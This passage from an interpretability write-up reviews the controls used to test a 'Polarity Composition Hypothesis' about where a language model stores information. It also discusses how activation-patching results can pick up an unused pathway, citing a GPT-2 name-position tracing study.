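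Doan and colleagues used two main controls. They fixed each learned part before testing it on new events with the specially chosen donors, which makes it less likely that the part holds the wrong quantity. They also replaced the part's values with those from random examples. Doing this at the end of the hypothesis lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 points more than doing the same to a random part of equal size.

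Neither control rules out an unused pathway. In the two-number example, inserting random values along the diagonal would also change the second number and disrupt the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend tracing how earlier layers write the information and how later ones read it. They did this successfully for the position of a name in GPT-2. Applying this to the Polarity Composition Hypothesis would mean finding the components that compare the two events and the two polarities, and checking that they behave the same way when the model runs without intervention.
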